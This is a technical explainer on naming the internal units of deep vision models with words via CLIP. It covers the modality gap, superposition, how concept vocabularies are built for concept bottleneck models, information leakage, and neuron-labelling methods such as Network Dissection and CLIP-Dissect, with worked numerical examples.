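# Text-labelled visual concepts in deep vision models, and why many are hard to interpret

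## Image features, CLIP's shared space for images and text, and what a concept is

A deep vision model is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and produces an answer, such as the name of an object or an outline of each thing in the scene. It computes many layers of intermediate numbers along the way. Training determines what those numbers respond to, so no engineer specifies their meaning. One branch of interpretability research tries to recover the meaning by labelling the numbers with words, such as "stripes" for a number that goes up when the picture contains stripes. These labels could reveal, for instance, that a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them. The usual tool for finding the words is CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. Some parts of a vision model get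 a convincing label this way, but many do not, because they respond to several unrelated things, share one meaning with other parts, or respond to something that only tends to appear alongside what the word names.

### From pixels to units

The model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights across the image, and each set produces a map of where its pattern occurs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for naming neurons, treats each map as one neuron and averages it over all positions to get a single number per image.

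Vision transformers work on patches instead. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), a method for grading image captions, uses a version of CLIP that divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. Twelve layers pass information between the patches, and the network then outputs an embedding of the whole image, a single vector of 512 numbers.

Those 512 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A neuron is one axis of an activation space like this, and a direction is any arrow in it, whether or not it lies along an axis. How far an image lies along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, activations of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A unit is anything that gives one number per input in this way. The term also covers the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a small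 extra network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned directions.

Neurons get special attention because their axes in activation space can differ from other directions, but this is not true in every layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately sets the axes apart and so encourages meanings to line up with them. Without such a function, one could rotate every activation vector and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the model's output, so the axes are as arbitrary as any other directions.

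### How CLIP scores an image against a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of coordinates. Each training step encodes a batch of N image–caption pairs and scales the 2N vectors to length one. It then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which gives N × N numbers. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

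The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is for the images

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where x stands for image vectors, y for caption vectors and τ for a learned number, the temperature. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the N similarities of one image into probabilities that add up to one; the loss falls as the true caption's share rises. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption over all images, and CLIP averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong captions to beat. The temperature ended at 1/100, which means that CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax. Researchers call this objective contrastive. It sets no target value for the similarity of a matching pair. The match only has to come out ahead.

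CLIP can classify images using the same comparison. Each class name goes into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", the text encoder encodes the sentences, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence is most similar to the image. In 2021, Radford and colleagues used this method to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The wording of the sentences matters because some class names are ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the construction machine and the bird, for example, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them.

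To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the vectors have three made-up coordinates instead of 512, and the image encoder turns a photograph of a dog into (0.80, 0, 0.60).

| Word | Text vector | Cosine with the image | Cosine × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.80, 0, −0.60) | 0.280 | 28.0 | 96% |
| cat | (0.76, 0.25, −0.60) | 0.248 | 24.8 | 4% |
| car | (0.70, 0.39, −0.60) | 0.200 | 20.0 | 0.03% |

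For "dog" the sum is 0.64 + 0 − 0.36 = 0.28. The sum for "cat" is only 0.032 lower, but after the multiplication by 100 that margin becomes odds of about 25 to 1. If "dog" is removed from the list, "cat" gets a probability of 99% for the same photograph. The percentage measures how well a word matches the photograph relative to the other words on the list, so a wrong word can still get a high percentage when the right one is missing.

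### The modality gap

The third coordinate in the example is positive for the image and negative for all three words, which lowers every image–word score by 0.36 without changing their order. The words are close together. The cosine between "dog" and "car" is 0.92, while the cosine between "dog" and the photograph of a dog is only 0.28.

CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of their shared space. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the distance was 0.82, on a sphere of radius one. The vectors of each kind lie within a narrow cone, so the average cosine was 0.47 between two arbitrary images and 0.51 between two arbitrary captions. Cosines between images and captions are much lower. Hessel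 and colleagues never saw a negative one and generally found values between roughly 0 and 0.4, which they multiplied by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.28 can therefore be a good score for a picture and its correct word, though it would be a poor one for two pictures.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues trace it to the start of training, when two networks with different random weights produce two different cones, and hold that the contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, started two encoders with identical weights and fed both of them altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap still opened, and a simple classifier could eventually identify which encoder every vector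 came from. At high temperatures, the classifier did no better than chance, and its accuracy changed steeply near a temperature of 0.09.

In their explanation, when the temperature τ is low, an image whose true caption ranks below a wrong one adds about (highest wrong similarity − true similarity)/τ to the loss. If training cannot correct the ranking, it can still reduce the loss by bringing all the similarities closer together, which happens when the text vectors form a tight cluster at some distance from the images. The digit experiment is small, but it shows that a gap can arise without different starting weights. Other proposed causes, collected in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), are mismatched pairs, insufficient training and biased information in the training data.

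Closing the gap does not always improve CLIP. When Mager and colleagues continued CLIP's training on captioned photographs, raising the temperature to 0.70 nearly eliminated the gap but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 51.9% to 15.5%. A gentler change, which included a few pairs of two images or two texts among the wrong pairs in the loss, reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 54.0%. So the gap itself does not seem to be what makes CLIP accurate.

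A labelling rule such as "accept a word if its cosine with the image vector exceeds 0.5" would reject nearly every correct word. A labelling method has to compare words for the same image, compare images for the same word, or first subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, as *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* does (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024).

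### Concepts, directions and superposition

A concept is a property of images that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped" or "dog". Bhalla and colleagues want a concept to be expressible in one or two words, while *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) counts any interpretable high-level property, including "wearing a hat". A network may compute features that fit neither definition. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to define a network's features as properties that people understand, because a system like AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might depend on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet.

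According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store features as directions. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by the degree to which its feature is present. An image of a striped dog would give some amount of the "striped" direction plus some amount of the "dog" direction. Only this sum has to be linear, and the network's computation of each feature from the pixels can be arbitrarily complex.

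A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that fit almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in tiny networks that had to pass five features through two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one fully active feature also registers as about 0.31 of each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as features seldom occur together. Superposition would also explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things, since a neuron's axis lies partly along several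 feature directions.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state the hypothesis as three conditions on a set of directions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at a time. They applied it to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without text, whose vectors have 768 numbers. With a dictionary of 32,000 directions, eight active per image patch, they reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

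None of those conditions involves human understanding. A dictionary could meet all three even if each direction tracked a blend of contrast, texture and position that nobody would recognise. Many statements of the hypothesis add that the directions match concepts people understand, but Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) object in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this part is assumed. In their view, the geometric conditions may be necessary for such a match but are not sufficient. Good reconstruction from few directions is evidence about geometry, but finding out whether people can understand the directions requires a separate test, with people or a proxy for them.

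The geometric part of the hypothesis also has problems in vision. Fel and colleagues found that their directions bunch together more than the hypothesis predicts, and suggest that concepts may be regions around typical examples rather than directions. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether 46 image encoders represent the step from two to three with the same direction in pictures of dots, spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. They always detected a consistent direction within one kind of picture. They found a shared direction between kinds in only 46.9% of cases, and in 18.3% for the change from dry to wet. CLIP-like models did better than models trained on class labels, but one word may still need several directions, depending on the kind of picture.

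A direction that predicts a concept well can still mislead. The standard check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) tested probes on simulated data with two known underlying factors. Probes recovered both factors almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once it was about 100 units wide. When the factors were used to predict the activations instead, they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the random network, compared with 99% in a suitably trained one. A successful probe for "striped" therefore shows that the information is available somewhere in the activations, but the model may not be organised around it.

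### Three questions about a labelled unit

A method may label a unit "dog", but whether the unit has one meaning depends on everything that activates it, not on the label. Oikarinen and Weng observed that not every neuron corresponds to a clear concept, but their method still returns a word for each one because it picks the best match from a list.

A unit may respond to exactly one thing and still have a label that is wrong or too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, the label "animal" fits every picture that activates it strongly. The error appears only with pictures of other animals, such as cats and horses, which don't activate the unit. Testing labels only on strongly activating inputs is one of the common practices that failed the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

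Testing whether a model uses a unit requires an intervention, such as switching the unit off and watching the output. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports such tests on convolutional networks, where removing feature maps that responded selectively to particular classes did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and one of them, a ResNet18 on a reduced version of ImageNet, gained over two percentage points of accuracy. Class selectivity is narrower than having one meaning, since a unit that responds only to stripes responds to both zebras and tigers and would count as less selective. But the results do show that a unit's importance can't be inferred from how selectively it responds to a class.

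A single direction can fit some definitions of a concept but not others. Fel and colleagues found that some of the directions in DINOv2's activations that a classifier relies on most are active everywhere in the picture except on the object being classified. Such a direction has a consistent meaning, but a label chosen by looking at whole pictures would probably name the object, where the direction is inactive.

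## How the list of candidate words is built

A labelling method can only return words in its concept vocabulary. If a unit responds to something the vocabulary has no word for, the method returns the nearest word available, as with "cat" for the dog in the worked example above, and does not mark it as a substitute.

### Where the words come from

The simplest source is a list of common words. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the 20,000 most common English words for every dataset. To explain a classifier's answer without repeating it, they delete some words for each class. For "tiger shark", they delete "tiger", "shark", the parent classes "fish" and "animal", the names of related species and any synonyms. Such a list works for any task, but it leaves out rare technical terms and contains only single words, such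 as "yellow" and "beak", not phrases like "yellow beak".

Image captions contain words that people use to describe pictures, and SpLiCE takes its vocabulary from frequent caption words. But selecting words by frequency may exclude some of those that CLIP handles best. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked up descriptions of birds in a public set of captioned images used to train CLIP models. When more captions resembled a description, those captions matched their own images less well. Lin and colleagues suspect that frequent descriptions tend to be coarse, like "animal", and correspond to no consistent visual pattern.

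A language model can list attributes for each class, including classes that general word lists don't cover. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday words, as the source of concepts for a classifier of 200 bird species. Accuracy was 74.31% with GPT-3's concepts and 2.19% with ConceptNet's, because ConceptNet had no concepts for names like "Groove billed Ani". But a language model generates its lists without access to the images. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) found that much of GPT-3's output about flowers was not visual. One of the top concepts for the Barberton daisy was that it is named after the city of Barberton.

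Experts know what to look for, but CLIP may not match their wording to images well. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified the same 200 bird species from CLIP's scores for 16 attributes. Accuracy was 48.55% with attributes from GPT-3 and 26.41% with attributes designed by people. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-3, because Yan and colleagues had searched its attributes for the most useful ones for the task.

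The last source is the images themselves. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show a multimodal language model ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't, and ask it to briefly describe the difference. They argue that a list fixed in advance may contain concepts that don't help with the task or that the model can't learn from its data. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also draw phrases from strongly activating images in their method, PCBM-ReD, but warn that a small sample can give noisy phrases that cover the dataset poorly. Phrases taken from images also leave out abstract and relational concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider this a weakness, although most other researchers in this field try to remove non-visual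 concepts.

### Label-free CBM and its filters

Much of the work on vocabularies comes from research on concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A CBM is a classifier that first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If z is the vector of image features, the usual form is

$$c = W_c z, \qquad \hat{y} = W_F c + b$$

where c holds one score per concept and ŷ one score per class. The appeal is that a person can read the weights in W_F, for example how much "four wheels" counts towards "automobile". The first CBMs, from 2020, needed people to mark which concepts were present in each training image. Label-free CBM, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, uses GPT-3 to write the concepts and CLIP to score them on the images.

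It gives GPT-3 three requests for every class: to list the most important features for recognising it, to list the things most commonly seen around it, and to give its superclasses. The second request deliberately brings in surroundings, so the vocabulary contains things that accompany an object as well as parts of it. GPT-3 answers each request twice, and five filters then shorten the combined list. This is what they did for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

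| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 177 |
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to class names | its text similarity to a class exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
| Near-duplicates | its text similarity to a concept already kept exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
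| Presence in the data | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Accurate projection | the trained unit's match with CLIP's scores is below 0.45 | "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The last filter runs after the training of W_c, which adjusts each unit so that its activations across the images follow CLIP's scores for its word. The "presence" filter actually measures how strongly CLIP responds to a word. CIFAR-10 has classes for horses, deer and dogs, so legs are present, but CLIP's scores for "legs" on these low-resolution pictures were too low to pass.

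The filters make the explanations more useful. Without them, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". The filters hardly affect accuracy, which was 86.26% with all five and 86.56% with none. Oikarinen and colleagues also had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list a second time. Accuracy was 71.89%, against an average of 71.95% with the first list, but the concepts and weights behind the same decision could be quite different between the two lists.

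Later methods have kept much of this procedure. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses two of the three requests, now with GPT-4, and applies similar filters. Comparing every pair of concepts takes too long for very large vocabularies, so *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) checks only each concept's 64 nearest neighbours for duplicates.

### How LaBo selects concepts

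LaBo, the method of Yang and colleagues, starts with far more text. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, a second language model splits them into short phrases, and a string search deletes the class names. From the candidates S_y for a class y, LaBo then selects a subset C_y, usually of 50 phrases, that makes this sum large:

$$\mathcal{F}(C_y)=\alpha\sum_{p\in C_y}D(p)+\beta\sum_{s\in S_y}\max_{p\in C_y}\cos(s,p)$$

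The first term favours phrases that discriminate between classes. LaBo averages CLIP's similarity between a phrase and the training images of each class, then divides each average by their total to get that class's share. D is the negative entropy of the shares. With ten classes, a phrase that fits all of them equally gets −log 10, or about −2.3, and a phrase that fits only one gets 0, the maximum. The second term favours a diverse subset. Every candidate s contributes the cosine between its text vector and that of the closest selected phrase p. Once "black cap" is in the subset, adding "black head" increases this term little. LaBo builds the subset greedily, one phrase at a time.

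Selection helps most when labelled images are scarce. With one training image per class, selected phrases gave an average accuracy of 63.03% over 11 datasets, compared with 59.24% for phrases drawn at random from the same candidates. With all the training images, the averages were 85.71% and 85.06%.

Yang and colleagues also asked people to judge the five highest-weighted phrases for a sample of classes. A phrase's factuality was the share it described of ten images of the class. Its groundability, which reflects how well CLIP's scores agree with human judgement, was the share it described of the ten images CLIP ranked highest for it. Compared with random choice, the selection rule that gave the best accuracy raised factuality slightly, from 22.8% to 24.0%, but lowered groundability from 22.5% to 14.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rule favouring more specific phrases, which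 are harder for CLIP to match to images. The low resolution of some datasets lowered both scores.

### Prompts that contain a shortcut

LaBo deletes class names for a good reason. A method by Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick keeps them, in prompts such as "California Gull, which has gray back and wings", and classifies an image by its average similarity to all the prompts of each class. The best-matching prompts then look like an explanation of the decision. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, tested whether the descriptions contribute anything, by shuffling them among the classes and then by removing the names. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on three of their nine datasets:

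| Prompt | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 71.6 | 63.1 | 91.8 |
| Class name and its own descriptions | 75.0 | 63.5 | 92.4 |
| Class name and shuffled descriptions | 70.1 | 62.1 | 91.6 |
| Descriptions only | 22.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

When CLIP matches a picture of a gull to the word "gull", the description in the same prompt also gets a high score. A correct description such as "gray back and wings" can therefore score highest even if CLIP has not matched those words to anything in the picture. The descriptions do have some effect, since on ImageNet the correct ones added 3.4 points and the shuffled ones subtracted 1.5. The collapse in the last row does not prove that CLIP can't recognise attributes, because many of the descriptions were not visual or were too general to separate the classes.

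Zang and colleagues conclude that CLIP does learn visual concepts, and they propose a way of finding them without the shortcut. They take three million captioned images, extract the objects mentioned in the captions with a grammatical parser, and ask GPT-3 for visual features of each object. The answers go into one shared list, so "white belly" is no longer tied to a particular bird. They then rank each concept by mutual information, which here measures how much knowing CLIP's similarity score for the concept and an image helps predict the language model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the concept belongs to the object in the caption. "Fish-eating" ranks low because CLIP's scores don't follow the language model's judgements. One weakness is that mutual information ignores the sign of a relation, so a concept would also rank high if CLIP consistently gave it lower scores when it belonged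 to the object than when it didn't.

In an optional further step, they fine-tune CLIP's final layers so that its concept scores fit the language model's table of which class has which attribute. This improved the concepts in their tests, but the scores then describe the altered CLIP, not the original.

In the human evaluation, a majority of three crowdworkers decided each rating. In random samples of 100 concepts per dataset, they rated 85.5% of the new concepts as visual, compared with 66.8% for LaBo, and 92.3% as free of class names, compared with 65.5% for LaBo. Yang and colleagues had reported only 4.8% non-visual phrases for LaBo, but their annotators saw the phrases with the largest weights, while Zang and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary. Non-visual phrases may therefore be common in the list but rarer among those with the largest weights.

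In a second test, crowdworkers judged whether the most heavily weighted concepts described correctly classified images of birds. They did in 67.3% of cases, compared with 24.2% for concepts picked at random from a language model's list. This is good evidence that the words fit the pictures, but weaker evidence about what CLIP responded to, because a crowdworker would also accept "white belly" if CLIP had responded to some other feature that white-bellied birds share.

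### Random words that work as well as descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues had noticed earlier, in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), that GPT-3's descriptions included "a sour and spicy smell" and, for the dish Peking duck, "webbed feet". So rather than just shuffling the descriptions, they replaced them with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m", and kept the class name in every prompt. Over eight datasets, one version of CLIP averaged 57.34% accuracy with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. With two other versions, GPT-3's descriptions beat the random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

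Their explanation is that averaging over many variants of a prompt gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means, whatever words are added. In support, accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description of each class instead of the average. Some meaningful additions did help. Adding the general category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised plain CLIP's average accuracy to 58.96%. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to the random text and the category raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

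Since every prompt contained the class name, this experiment provides little evidence about vocabularies without class names. Yan and colleagues tested such a vocabulary by scoring bird photographs against phrases of one to five random English words and training a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate as with GPT-3's attributes. With 256 it was still close, but with 64 its accuracy dropped sharply.

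Nonsense words can work in a classifier because their scores can preserve the information in the image features. Suppose the features are two numbers, a and b, and two nonsense words give the scores a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a and half the difference is b, so a classifier trained on the scores can do anything it could have done with the original features. A single word would lose part of the information. CLIP's image vectors in this experiment had 512 coordinates, and the vectors of random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions, so 512 phrases preserve almost all the information. Yan and colleagues found that phrases with similar vectors, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", did worse than random words when many were used but better when few were used.

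Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, turned the argument into a theorem. Let d be the number of image features, k the number of concepts, and w the weights of any linear classifier on the features. If the concept weights W_c are random, the expected squared error in imitating that classifier is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d,$$

and zero once k reaches d. Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features along any direction. Accuracy therefore can't validate a vocabulary. With enough concepts, the final layer can reach the same accuracy whether the words are apt, wrong or meaningless, because it uses the scores as a re-encoding of the image features. The literature calls this information leakage: the concept scores carry information about the class that has nothing to do with the meaning of the words.

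### Fewer concepts, and tests other than accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts each class may use. They measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. They recommend comparing methods at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to inspect. Their method, VLG-CBM, also changes how concepts get their training labels. GPT-3 proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector then tries to draw a box around each one in the images of that class. VLG-CBM discards concepts that never get a confident box, to remove entries like "loud music" that Label-free CBM had kept. The table gives accuracies in per cent at an NEC of 5.

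| Method | CIFAR-10, CLIP features | ImageNet, CLIP features | Birds, CLIP features | Birds, features of a bird classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept weights | 67.55 | 18.04 | 25.37 | 68.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 52.88 | 31.35 | 53.51 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 24.27 | 41.97 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 59.74 | 60.38 | 75.79 |

With CLIP features, the NEC limit separates meaningful concepts from random ones. It works less well in the last column, where random weights beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. Those features come from a network already trained on the same bird species, so even a few random mixtures of them probably contain a lot of information about the species. A small NEC therefore reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out.

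The limit also makes explanations more complete. Explanations often list only the top five concepts, so Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights and counted how many predictions changed. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, trained at an NEC of 5, compared with 49% for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, both trained without such a limit. For those two models, then, the top five concepts often did not account for the decision.

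De Santis and colleagues object that VLG-CBM's concepts still leak class information, because the detector searches each image only for the concepts that GPT-3 proposed for that image's class. If GPT-3 lists "yellow beak" for one species but omits it for another that also has one, only images of the first species can get the label, and the concept partly encodes which species it was listed for. Their own procedure balances the images for each concept across classes and uses a multimodal model to check whether the concept is present.

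In the most direct recent test of whether the vocabulary matters, Tapli and colleagues trained CBMs on 100 ImageNet classes using either random letter strings or Roman law terms as the concept list. Linear models of the Label-free CBM type still exceeded 85% accuracy. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so such a model can act as an ordinary classifier on the image features and make no real use of the concepts. When the researchers added a simple nonlinear function to the step that computes the concept scores, using an irrelevant vocabulary lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy therefore became more sensitive to the choice of words, but the model with irrelevant words still did far better than the 1% expected from guessing.

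They also propose a check that needs no classifier. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, turn the scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches 4.61 when all 100 score the same. On the ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On birds, the human-designed attributes averaged 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The measure ranks the lists correctly in both cases, but the difference between a good vocabulary and an absurd one is much smaller when the classes are closely related.

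Lin and colleagues test a vocabulary by comparing it with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. They remove class names from the descriptions on the list, represent each image by its CLIP scores for all the descriptions, and find its nearest neighbours among the other images. They then check how many of these are also its neighbours in DINOv2. Random descriptions produced much less overlap than meaningful ones, even where classification accuracy was comparable. The test rates a list as a whole, so it can't identify bad entries in a good list. Class names alone scored highest of all, although a list of them wouldn't explain how a classifier tells the classes apart.

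## Labelling a neuron with its best-matching word

A labelling method needs a rule for matching words in the concept vocabulary to neurons. Researchers record a neuron's activations on a set of probing images, and most rules compare how strongly the neuron responds to each image with how well a word describes that image. Ratings of how well the word fits can come from human annotators, CLIP or a language model.

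### Network Dissection and MILAN

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, relied mainly on human annotators. They merged several collections into one called Broden, in which most concepts have an outline accurate to the pixel. Its vocabulary includes 584 objects, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions in all images exceed. It then enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the image, marks the region above that level, and compares this region with the outlines of every concept:

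$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M is the marked region of neuron k in image x, L is the outline of concept c, and IoU stands for intersection over union. If a neuron's marked regions contain 1,000 pixels, the outlines of dogs contain 3,000 and the two share 400, the union is 3,600 and the IoU is 0.11. A neuron counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. Marking a fixed 0.5% of all pixels puts common concepts at a disadvantage. A colour that covers a quarter of all pixels can reach an IoU of only about 0.5/25, or 0.02, even if the neuron responds to nothing else.

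Crowdworkers checked labels for only those neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that people had already described convincingly. They accepted 37% of the labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden's limited range of simple colours and textures. A neuron that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score however clear its meaning is, and adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in many images.

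They also used the method to compare individual neurons with arbitrary directions in activation space. Randomly rotating the fifth layer's activations keeps all the information, but it reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. The neurons in that layer therefore matched human concepts much better than arbitrary directions did.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) dropped the fixed list. Its method, MILAN, uses a captioning model to write descriptions such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Crowdworkers supplied the training data by describing what the 15 most strongly activating image regions had in common, for about 20,000 units in seven networks. From 50 candidate descriptions, MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

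$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would use description d for the image regions E, and p(d) is the probability that they would use it for any neuron at all. Without the second term, vague descriptions that suit many neurons would tend to win.

MILAN agreed better with human descriptions than Network Dissection did, but it had trouble with unfamiliar content and called brass instruments noodle dishes. Agreement with these descriptions is also a weak test. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) found that giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored higher than any labelling method.

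### How CLIP-Dissect works

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without outlines or human descriptions. It takes N probing images and M words, usually the 20,000 most common English words, and proceeds in three steps.

First, CLIP encodes all the images and words as vectors. The dot product of image vector i and word vector m becomes the entry in row i and column m of a matrix P, so each column holds one word's scores on all the images. Second, the model under study processes the same images, which gives neuron k a vector q of N activations. Third, a similarity function compares q with every column of P, and the word with the highest similarity becomes the label. Neither model has access to both the neuron and the words, so the only link between a neuron and its label is a similar pattern of high and low values over the images.

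The obvious similarity function is the cosine:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\cos}(t_m,q_k)=\frac{P_{:,m}\cdot q_k}{\lVert P_{:,m}\rVert\,\lVert q_k\rVert}$$

It performs poorly. Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron, which are usually the great majority.

Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) uses only the set B of the neuron's most strongly activating images. For each image, a softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the row of P, multiplied by a constant a, into probabilities p(t | x). The score of a word is then

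$$\mathrm{WPMI}(t_m,k)=\sum_{x\in B_k}\log p(t_m\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

$$p(t_m)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\;\prod_{x\in B_j}p(t_m\mid x)$$

where C is the set of all neurons in the layer. The first term is high if the word fits all the images in B. The second has the same purpose as in MILAN. CLIP gives some words fairly high scores for almost any picture, and these words would otherwise become the label of many neurons. Subtracting the average over the layer favours a word that fits this neuron's images better than it fits other neurons' images.

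The following made-up example has four images, three words and a neuron that responds most strongly to stripes.

| Image | Activation | Score for "stripes" | Score for "photo" | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 9 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Striped shirt | 8 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Brown horse | 7 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| White horse | 7 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The cosines are 0.992 for "stripes", 0.994 for "photo" and 0.962 for "horse". "Photo" has the highest cosine because the neuron also responds moderately to the two horses, so its activations are fairly even and close to the constant scores for "photo".

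For WPMI, let B contain the top two images and let a be 10. The softmax gives "stripes" a probability of 0.351 for the zebra and 0.416 for the shirt, and their product is 0.146. Suppose the layer has one other neuron, whose top images are the two horses. With λ = 1, WPMI is the logarithm of the ratio in the fourth column.

| Word | Product for this neuron | Average over both neurons | Ratio | WPMI |
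|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 0.146 | 0.083 | 1.76 | 0.56 |
| photo | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| horse | 0.033 | 0.108 | 0.30 | −1.20 |

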